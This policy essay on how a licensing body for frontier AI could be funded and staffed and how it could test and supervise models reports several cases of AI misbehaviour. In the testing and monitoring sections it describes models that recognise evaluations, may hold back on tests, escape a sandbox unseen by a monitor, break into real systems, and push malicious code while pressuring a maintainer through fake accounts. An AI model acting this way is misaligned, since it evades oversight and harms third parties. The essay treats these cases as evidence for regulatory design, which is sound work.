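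An on-site examiner could see what a company leaves out of its application. At Boeing, an examiner with access to every file would have had a fair chance of finding the alarming MCAS simulator result that the FAA apparently never saw. On-site examiners could matter even more in AI, because developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and a review that starts 30 days before release begins too late to cover that use.

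But examiners who spend years among the same engineers are prone to the problem Kwak worries about, coming to see the company's point of view as common sense. They may also hope for a job there at several times their salary. One important difference from Boeing's unit members is that the company would not employ them or set their pay. Moving them to another developer every couple of years would help, as would having colleagues who have never worked on site review their findings. But there are so few developers that rotating examiners would soon know the staff at all of them.

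## Funding and staffing an AI licensing body

It is also risky to fund a licensing body from fees on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because there are so few of them. The FDA spreads its annual drug fees over about 2,800 products. If a company stops selling a drug that comes in five strengths, the agency loses about 0.14 per cent of its yearly fee target. An AI body would collect from about six companies and might lose a sixth or more of its money if one of them left.

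### A budget with six payers

The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of what an AI licensing body would cost. The government's science department plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). A body that also wrote standards, heard appeals and issued licences would probably cost more.

Six developers could split the £60 million equally or in proportion to revenue. The table uses invented figures for revenue from AI alone, because actual revenues are hard to compare. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, put OpenAI's revenue in early April at a rate of roughly $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at a higher rate, but the two companies calculate revenue differently. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a fee on total revenue would charge them mainly for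 their advertising business.

| Developer | AI revenue | Equal fee | Fee by revenue | Share of budget if fees follow revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40bn | £10m | £24m | 40% |
| B | $30bn | £10m | £18m | 30% |
| C | $15bn | £10m | £9m | 15% |
| D | $8bn | £10m | £4.8m | 8% |
| E | $5bn | £10m | £3m | 5% |
| F | $2bn | £10m | £1.2m | 2% |

With equal fees, no company provides more than 17 per cent of the budget, but the share of revenue that F pays is twenty times A's, which could discourage new developers. Fees based on revenue are easier on F, but A and B then provide 70 per cent of the budget together.

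If A withdraws under equal fees, the body loses £10 million, which the other five can replace by paying £2 million more each. If fees are set by revenue, it loses £24 million. The others' fees would have to rise by two-thirds to fill the gap, and B would then pay £30 million, half the budget.

A drug company can't keep selling its drugs if it stops paying the FDA, and a compulsory AI licence would put A in the same position. A could still merge with B, fall behind and drop out of the group that needs a licence, or fight its bill in court. In a voluntary scheme, it could also stop paying. If A's fees stopped, the body might have to dismiss testers in the middle of a review. The body could protect itself with a reserve as large as the biggest payer's annual fee, here £24 million, or about 21 weeks of spending. The FDA's usable reserve at the start of fiscal 2026 covered about 11.5 weeks.

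The companies could easily afford all this. £60 million is about $80 million, or a third of 1 per cent of OpenAI's sales at the April rate.

### Keeping the money out of the payers' reach

A compulsory levy paid into the treasury would work better than a reserve. A company that refused to pay would owe the government tax, and the licensing body's budget would stay the same. American aviation taxes, including the tax on passenger tickets, work roughly like this, and individual payers have no leverage over the FAA. The arrangement depends on Congress continuing to appropriate the money, which it has done for the FAA apart from interruptions such as the 2018–19 shutdown. For AI, Congress has so far given the federal testing centre $10 million a year, so a levy could raise plenty of money without the licensing body receiving it.

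Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a levy that would bypass annual budgets. Companies that supply computing power would pay it to a federally supervised industry body and pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on computing. At 0.1 per cent, $80 billion of spending would raise $80 million. The levy would spread the cost far beyond six developers, though some of the largest suppliers, such as Google and Amazon, also build models. It would have to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, or a developer with its own data centres would escape it.

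Governments can also promise money for several years. The British plan does this less firmly than it appears to, because DSIT describes its figures as a guide and keeps the right to move money away from work that disappoints it. The institute's allocation falls from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million and then stays flat. With inflation of 2 per cent, the last year's £60 million would be worth about £56.5 million in first-year prices. The department says the money will maintain current operations, though the institute will probably have more capable models to test each year. A multi-year budget for a licensing body should therefore rise with inflation and with the number of models it must review.

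The FDA can't use drug fees unless Congress keeps up its own contribution. Spending triggers like this work only if there is already a decent level of public spending to protect, and for AI there isn't. If Congress copied the rule and set the minimum at the testing centre's current $10 million, companies could provide $70 million of an $80 million budget, or 87.5 per cent, without breaking it. A minimum share would work better than a minimum sum. For example, Congress could require taxpayers to provide at least 40 per cent of the budget and reduce the fees gradually if public funding fell short, because cutting them off completely would punish the body for Congress's failure.

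Congress could set the time limit for AI reviews by law, as the EU does for medicines, instead of letting companies negotiate it. But Congress would have to choose the limit with little experience of how long a thorough review takes. Companies already use time as leverage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites reports that developers have demanded extremely fast results from outside evaluators.

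### Paying for standards separately

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would keep industry money away from one part of the work altogether. Their article, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026, divides the job into three:

- writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which only neutral, non-industry money would fund;
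- building shared testing tools, which the developers would pay for through an engineering body such as MLCommons;
- evaluating the models, which public-interest institutions would do, for instance a defence research organisation together with a civil rights group.

EASA already splits its funding in roughly this way. The split makes sense because a company gains more from a favourable standard than from one lenient test. A standard applies to every later model, and even an honest evaluator can pass a dangerous system if the standard is weak.

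The proposal says that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the standards, but it doesn't make clear whether a compulsory levy would count as neutral once the treasury had collected it. It probably should, since the payer can't withhold it. The alternative is general taxation or foundations, and a foundation may own AI shares. The proposal also doesn't address how testing tools affect standards. If developers pay for excellent tests of hacking and none of manipulation, the people writing the standards will find it much easier to set a limit on hacking than on manipulation. They should therefore decide which tools the developers' money pays for.

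Nguyen and colleagues also want each developer to promise, in a single agreement, several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. This would help in a voluntary scheme, but the law should require both if the scheme is compulsory.

### The case for industry money

Industry funding deserves serious consideration because public funding has a poor record in this field. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, almost as much as the government agency that supervises it, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). It doesn't have to wait for Congress to approve its budget each year. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* makes much the same argument for AI.

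Thomas accepts that an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members with outsized influence, but argues that so few companies would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. Each developer would want the body to examine its rivals properly. Fees would do little to keep newcomers out, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a private board may be better protected from a president than a government commission.

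These are good reasons to make the industry pay, but not to let six companies negotiate the amount. The drug evidence supports making the industry pay, since extra staff sped up FDA reviews whether fees or taxes paid for the hiring. Thomas seems to have moved the same way, from proposing fees from AI developers in April 2026 to proposing the levy on computing by July, partly to reduce any one developer's power over the budget.

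### Shares in AI companies

Funding would make a licensing body independent only if its staff were independent too, and many people who understand frontier models own part of a company that builds them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that excluding all of these people could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company being audited, but would let other team members who hold shares take part if they disclose them.

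Requiring staff only to disclose their shares in developers is too lenient for a licensing body. Suppose a tester earns $250,000 a year and owns $5 million of a developer's shares. If a refused licence cut the share price by 5 per cent, the tester would lose the equivalent of a year's salary, even after disclosing the shares.

Recusal wouldn't help much either. An FDA reviewer with shares in one drug company can still work on hundreds of others. The six AI developers compete for many of the same customers, so a tester with shares in one could profit from a decision against any of the other five. European judges applied the same reasoning to experts with ties to a rival drug. If an AI licensing body applied it consistently, that tester couldn't work on any of the six.

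The FDA's ban on owning shares in regulated companies works because new staff can sell their shares and the government can let them postpone the tax. AI staff have often been unable to sell at short notice because their employers were private, but that is changing. Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, according to Fortune, so a licensing body could now require its former staff to sell, with the same tax relief. Recruits with shares they couldn't yet sell could build testing tools but take no part in decisions until they sold. The body would have to allow broad index funds, although they hold several AI companies, because hardly anyone with a pension could comply otherwise.

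### Pay, cooling-off periods and movement between jobs

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. At that rate, $80 million would hire 80 engineers and leave nothing for computing. But according to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff on £66 million a year, so many capable people evidently accept much less. Some may want to serve the public, but others may expect the job to lead to a better-paid one at a developer.

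A cooling-off period, during which former staff may not join the companies they examined, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But it would be expensive. A tester who earned $250,000 and could get $1 million from a developer would lose up to $1.5 million during a two-year ban, compared with at most $112,000 for a patent examiner. To compensate a tester who planned to stay for three years, the body would have to triple the salary.

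American law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. An examiner can spend that year at one of thousands of other banks, but an AI tester who had examined all six developers could not join any of them. The licensing body could solve this by paying departing testers their old salary for the year. If ten left annually, that would cost $2.5 million, or about 3 per cent of an $80 million budget. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends considering cooling-off periods for a different reason, to stop evaluators from taking one developer's secrets to a rival, so developers might support the rule. A ban much longer than a year would do more harm than good because technical knowledge in the field goes out of date so quickly.

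People already move between public roles and AI companies. Tino Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier AI, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, and then stepped down to join the company, according to Anthropic. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. Neither move proves that the person favoured the company while in a public role. But a rule that covered only salaried licensing staff would miss advisers like Cuéllar, who may influence what the standards require.

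In April 2026 the US testing centre hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as its director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

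A director's recent job with an applicant is a real conflict of interest, but the public can't tell whether officials acted because of it or because of their quarrel with Anthropic. A written rule would have settled the matter before anyone made an offer. The FAA bars new inspectors from overseeing a former employer for two years, which works because they have other companies to inspect. An AI tester from Anthropic could still work on the other five developers after selling any shares. A director from Anthropic would have more difficulty because the job covers all six developers, so the body would need a deputy with the authority to decide Anthropic's cases alone.

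### Evaluators who need the developers

A licensing body would probably hire outside evaluators for some tests, since few people can do them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred dedicated evaluators of frontier AI. Many of their employers depend on AI developers for contracts, and nearly all depend on them for access to unreleased models. Free computing credits create the same kind of dependence, because the developer can stop providing them.

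In other industries, an audit firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An AI auditor could hardly stay under either limit. If it worked only for the six frontier developers and each paid the same, each would provide nearly 17 per cent. To bring each share down to 10 per cent, the auditor would have to earn 40 per cent of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher threshold, but although that would be easier to meet, it would not make the auditor less dependent on its clients.

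Access to models may be a harder problem to fix than funding. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who may examine their models and how closely, and researchers who probe them without permission can lose access or face legal threats. Even without a threat, evaluators may soften a report to keep their access to future models.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Early trials suggest that these evaluators can still report bad news. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that changing a single setting at Anthropic could make the company misclassify the activity of its own AI agents, so that its monitoring would probably miss much of it. But when METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into another company's systems,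 it couldn't question the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes both cases and supports embedding evaluators in this way. It also suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A licensing body should forbid such clauses, because readers would never know how many critical reports went unpublished.

New state laws don't fully remove evaluators' dependence on developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that a September 2026 California law lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but doesn't require any developer to use them. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit each year from 2028. The developer will still hire the auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

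Paying AI evaluators from a pooled fund would stop developers from controlling their fees. In Gujarat, auditors could also be assigned at random because many firms could do the same job, but AI evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, and a random draw is pointless if only one organisation can do the test. Until more organisations can do each test, the licensing body would have to assign evaluators itself and repeat some of their tests. It would also need a legal right to see the models, since developers could still deny access to an evaluator whose fee is guaranteed.

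Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Thomas is doubtful, because insurers of computer systems have struggled for years with secret and quickly outdated information. Brundage and colleagues concede that little evidence shows which payment model works best, and call for urgent research. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but this doesn't weaken their warning about developers who pay their own auditors.

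Whether strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave enough candidates depends on where the body recruits. If it needed 100 testers and there were 300 independent evaluators, it would have to hire a third of them. If its rules barred half of the 300, hiring 100 would leave only 50 eligible evaluators outside the body to check its work, so it would have to recruit from developers too. It could still do that if it banned staff from owning shares in developers but gave them time to sell, kept them off their former employer's cases for two years, and paid them to stay out of the industry for a year after leaving. It could not if it barred anyone who had ever worked for a developer. Company engineers with knowledge that nobody else had could appear as expert witnesses, as specialists with conflicts do at the European Medicines Agency.

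### Research on influence in AI policy

Researchers have described many ways AI companies try to influence policy, but they have rarely shown that these efforts changed a particular decision. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study based on interviews with 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence through academic research, and nine the selective release of information. The experts worried mainly that the United States would end up with weak rules or none.

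The interviews show what informed observers believed in 2024, but not how often each method worked, and nobody in the sample spoke for the companies. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85 per cent of them, but the count doesn't measure whether the lobbying succeeded.

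Influence through research is easier to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent paper that called for AI policy based on scientific evidence, and found that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. Their advice may still have been sound, but officials who relied on the paper could not have learned of these ties from it. A licensing body could refuse to consider outside research unless its authors declared their income and shares.

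Birhane and colleagues sorted methods of capture into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types involved public arguments and the framing of research, or evading existing law and disputing its interpretation. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also depends on what journalists chose to report, so a public advertising campaign is more likely to appear in it than a private conversation with an official.

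*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that a central regulator could also be captured by teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose incomes AI may threaten. The first point fits the interviews, in which experts feared weak rules more than strict ones. The second is a reason not to give people in those professions a licensing body's public seats merely because they don't work for AI companies.

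*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests a common theory of regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

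This is good evidence that businesses weren't winning the written debate by volume of evidence. It is little evidence of whom the final decision favored, because the study counted what people sent and not what officials did with it. Companies may also leave their best material out of public comments if they can present it in a meeting. The FDA publishes minutes of its fee negotiations with drug companies. If an AI licensing body published minutes of every meeting with a developer, researchers could compare what companies asked for with what they got.

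## Tests, delegation and licence withdrawal for AI systems

Even with secure funding and independent staff, a licensing body would need a clearly defined product to license. The FDA approves each drug for a stated use, but a general-purpose AI system has no single use. Its developer can also change it within hours, and the developer's staff may have worked with it for months before outsiders can buy it.

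### What an AI licence would cover

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, are the easiest thing to define because two sets are either identical or not. But the same weights can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A model that only answers questions can't break into a hospital's computers by itself, but the same model might if it had internet access and permission to run programs.

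A licence would therefore have to cover the model's weights together with the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools the model can use and the people who may use it. For example, a developer might get permission to offer version 4 of its model through its own servers, with the filters against hacking requests switched on and web browsing allowed, but payments blocked.

Researchers disagree about whether to license models or only their uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based partly on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring one approval before a model reaches the market and another for high-risk uses. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks FDA-style review works best for particular uses and may be unworkable for the underlying model.

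Who should test an AI system probably depends on the hazard. Whether a model gives good advice about chest pain depends on how a clinic uses it, and a medical regulator can test that. A model that can break into company networks has that ability in every product built on it, so it makes little sense for each customer to test for it separately.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* criticises AI policy for concentrating on risk and neglecting whether systems work. Drug companies have to show that their products work as well as that they are safe, and a regulator could require the same for a medical chatbot. But for a general-purpose model, nobody could add up the benefits to programmers, students and chemists and weigh the total against the chance of a serious cyberattack. A licence for such a model could more realistically certify that specified dangers stay below published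 limits under specified conditions, which would make it closer to a type certificate than to a drug approval.

### The case for copying drug and aircraft licensing

Regulators who act only after an injury often act too late to repair the damage, as the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* points out. Licensing could prevent the injury, provided that four things are true:

1. The regulator can identify the products that need a licence.
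2. Tests can reveal a product's main hazards before release.
3. The product stays similar enough to the one tested for the results to remain valid.
4. The regulator can find and stop people who sell or use the product without a licence.

This list condenses the conditions that *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies as the basis for drug regulation. The conditions hold fairly well for drugs, partly because governments and professions spent decades creating them. For instance, companies register a drug before they test it on people, and insurers help to keep unapproved treatments out of ordinary medicine. Carpenter and Ezell thought AI might not meet the conditions yet, but that new rules and better tests could change this. Some later evidence is discouraging.

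### Identifying models by computing

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for coverage by the California and New York laws. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in one training run.

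Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, another user pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that exceeded the threshold. The threshold may therefore apply to the models that matter most, at least for now.

Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, the figure the EU already uses. That would help temporarily. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years.

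OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss misses what a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, has an interest in which measure governments choose, but the loss figures come from OpenAI.

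The amount of computing a company uses is still a useful warning sign. Kaplan says computing remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments need so much of it. A licensing body could require a licence from any company whose total spending on AI computing passes a threshold, then test that company's models to decide which ones need close review.

### Tests that a model can recognise

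Testers can already measure some hazards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that models have found previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Tests of hacking ability therefore measure something models already do in the real world.

Carpenter and Ezell worry more about hazards that nobody has thought of. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have good statistics on it, but AI testers are more like the officials who ran financial stress tests before 2008 and never tried a severe enough fall in house prices.

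Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release trial, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), which reports on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A drug can't behave better because it is in a trial. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

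A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 addressed this more directly by examining the model's internal activity. It rated 43 per cent of transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a licensing body couldn't tell how far to discount a good result.

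Monitoring after release, which could make up for weak tests, is also getting harder. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

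The tests themselves can do harm. During AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and was ready to resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A licensing body in that position would have to keep applicants waiting or decide without its most important test results.

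Tests before release are a better basis for refusing a licence than for granting one. Breaking into a network during a test proves that a model has that ability, but failing to do so does not prove that the model lacks it, because the model may have held back.

### Models in use before release

A licence that a developer needs only before selling a model may come too late. In November 2026, Anthropic's staff had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best Claude model then on sale. This 6.9-point gap is wider than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

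Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger from misalignment, the failure of a model to act as its developer intends. For most kinds of known misalignment, the company thinks customers' use is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company. The comparison excludes deliberate misuse by criminals. A licence at the point of sale would do more to address such misuse than to address misalignment.

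Drug law requires permission before the first human trial. An unreleased AI model may need an early check even more than an unapproved drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that failed drugs mostly sit unused and few people would want to steal them, whereas a thief could copy an abandoned model and use it.

### Updates and new tools

AI developers keep changing their products, whereas an approved medicine should keep the same ingredients from year to year. Even small changes to an AI system can matter a great deal. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples, can change which tasks a model will carry out, and so can changes to the software around it. For example, a developer could pass its tests with a chatbot and later use the same weights to control a web browser for days at a time.

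Customers also change models by adding their own tools and filters. They usually know less about the model than the developer does and have fewer people to test the result. Carpenter and Ezell think these changes make it hard even to decide when a model counts as new.

### Finding and stopping unlicensed models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the filters and run it privately. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites to take down dangerous models. This would slow their spread, but no regulator could recover the copies already downloaded.

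The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a licensing body refuses to license a closed model because it is too good at hacking, a downloadable model with similar skills may well appear within a year, perhaps from a country without licensing. The refusal would still give software companies time to fix the flaws such a model could exploit. It would help much less against a danger that nobody can fix in a few months, such as instructions for making a weapon.

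Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that supply computing power could detect unreported training runs, because frontier models need large data centres. Kaplan's figures weaken that idea. The less computing a capable model needs, the easier it is to train one unnoticed, and backslashN fears that this also undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres.

A single approval just before release is therefore a poor fit for AI. Licensing looks more workable for a few large developers that keep their model weights on their own servers. Several procedures from medicine and aviation could help a regulator supervise these developers.

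### Permission in stages

An AI licensing body could give permission step by step, as drug regulators do:

1. The developer reports a large training run before it begins.
2. After safety tests, the developer may use the finished model internally.
3. A limited group of known customers may use it.
4. The developer may release it to everyone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends advance notice of large training runs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested waiting some days after training a new model before using it internally to help with research on more capable AI.

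Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI rules but thinks evaluating internal models before they help build their successors is practical, at least in principle. He doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because public use can't reveal what a model would do with access to a developer's research tools.

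Granting permission early is risky if the developer never supplies the remaining evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Permission for an AI system could expire automatically unless the developer supplied the promised data on time, so the company would lose money by being late.

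### Approving major changes

MCAS showed the danger of defining a change to a certified design too narrowly. An AI licensing body should define a major change by what it lets the model do. Major changes would include new weights, weaker filters, access to new tools and longer periods of work without supervision, but not a friendlier tone.

If every update needed a full review, developers might delay repairs to their safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to list foreseeable changes in their first risk assessment, and a licensing body could approve some of these in advance. It might allow monthly retraining as long as scores on a fixed set of hazard tests rose by no more than 2 per cent each time. It would also have to track the cumulative rise, because twelve such rises compound to about 27 per cent in a year.

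### Company testers and resident examiners

Developers will probably run most of the routine tests. The licensing body should write the procedure and keep some tests secret. As in aviation, delegation would also need random rechecks and company testers who can contact the regulator without fear for their jobs.

Outside access can help even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake, and found three break-ins to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, including one or more that showed a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*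 (2026).

Access is less useful if the developer controls what the evaluator can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR kept the right to say so. An examiner from a licensing body should be able to send everything to the body, which would decide what to publish.

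Resident examination also requires a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, while the frontier AI field has a few hundred dedicated evaluators. At first, an AI licensing body could place only a few examiners in each company and would have to choose carefully what they examined.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and the businesses that build on their models to report incidents, including near misses. It suggests that professional users such as doctors could report them too. These reports would reveal hazards that no one had thought to test for.

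However, a company can only report what it notices. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would not have shortened that seven-month delay. Developers should also have to keep records of what their models do and search those records regularly.

Someone other than the tester or the developer should investigate the worst cases. After the July incident, AISI examined its own security and the model's behaviour, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis, according to AISI (2026). Both deserve credit for publishing their findings. But AISI had a test design to defend, because it had given the model internet access, and Anthropic had a product to defend. A body like the NTSB would have neither of these conflicts of interest.

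Such an investigator would need access to the logs, the staff and the exact version of the model, since an updated one might behave differently. Unlike a crash investigator, the investigator could replay the incident hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

### Suspension and appeal

The Ada Lovelace Institute says regulators should be able to make developers restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model. The mildest measure that works is usually best. An official might switch off one tool, limit the model to verified customers or order a return to the previous version. Hospitals and businesses may depend on a model by the time someone finds a fault, so the developer should keep an older licensed version ready.

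People who did not issue the order should hear any appeal. The order should stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could keep a dangerous model on sale by appealing. To protect the developer, the order should lapse after a short fixed period unless officials have reproduced the fault.

### Why vague test standards help a conflicted evaluator

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that tests of AI models' capabilities are not on track to play the role people expect of them. Weak tests are a problem even for an honest evaluator, and they make it easier for one who wants to please the developer to report favourable results.

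If a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who tries only once will probably see it fail. The chance of seeing at least one success is 40 per cent with ten attempts and over 99 per cent with 100. If the standard doesn't fix the number of attempts, the evaluator can try once, truthfully report that the model failed and keep the client happy.

Gujarat's pollution auditors falsified their reports by inventing readings, which repeat measurements could expose. Here the evaluator tried once and hasn't lied, and a second evaluator who also tried once would agree 95 per cent of the time. Evaluators have similar freedom in choosing the tools, the time allowed and the wording of the task. A good standard would fix all of these and require evaluators to report every attempt.

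Lorica prefers Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester, to credit rating agencies as a model for AI evaluation. Both take payment from the companies they assess, so the advantage of Underwriters Laboratories must lie mainly in its standards. An evaluator has little room to favour a client when the prescribed test has a clear result, such as whether a cable catches fire.

Good standards take time to develop. According to *Trust but Verify*, governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. It defends California's law as a way to gather evidence first. American drug law developed in roughly that order. A 1906 law let officials remove bad drugs from sale, officials began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in the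 same way, but admit that the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough. A reasonable compromise would be to license models now for hazards with fairly good tests, such as hacking, and require only reports on other hazards.

### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the largest developers from competition. If the tests cost $20 million, they add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project but 40 per cent to a $50 million one. This objection has grown stronger as the computing needed for capable models has fallen. Without licensing, smaller companies might catch up, though they would still have to pay for experiments.

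The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests easier rules for smaller companies with fewer users. But the number of users is a poor guide to danger, since one criminal with a model that is good at hacking can do a lot of damage. It would be safer to charge small developers less for the same tests, and to exempt only models that score far below the limits on a quick first test.

Delay is another serious drawback. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by mid-November, so a ten-month review like the FDA's would have outlasted three versions. A delay of a few weeks seems more bearable. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, although a company behind its competitors might find this harder. If a model could help defenders repair software, the licensing body could let them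 use it during the review.

Developers also worry that a regulator would leak their methods. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as protecting information that could speed up its rivals. This concern is legitimate, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. The FDA already handles trade secrets from competing drug companies. An AI licensing body could publish its results and reasons while withholding training methods and anything that would help an attacker. Outsiders would have to take some of its findings on trust, so they would need to know that its staff had no stake in the outcome.

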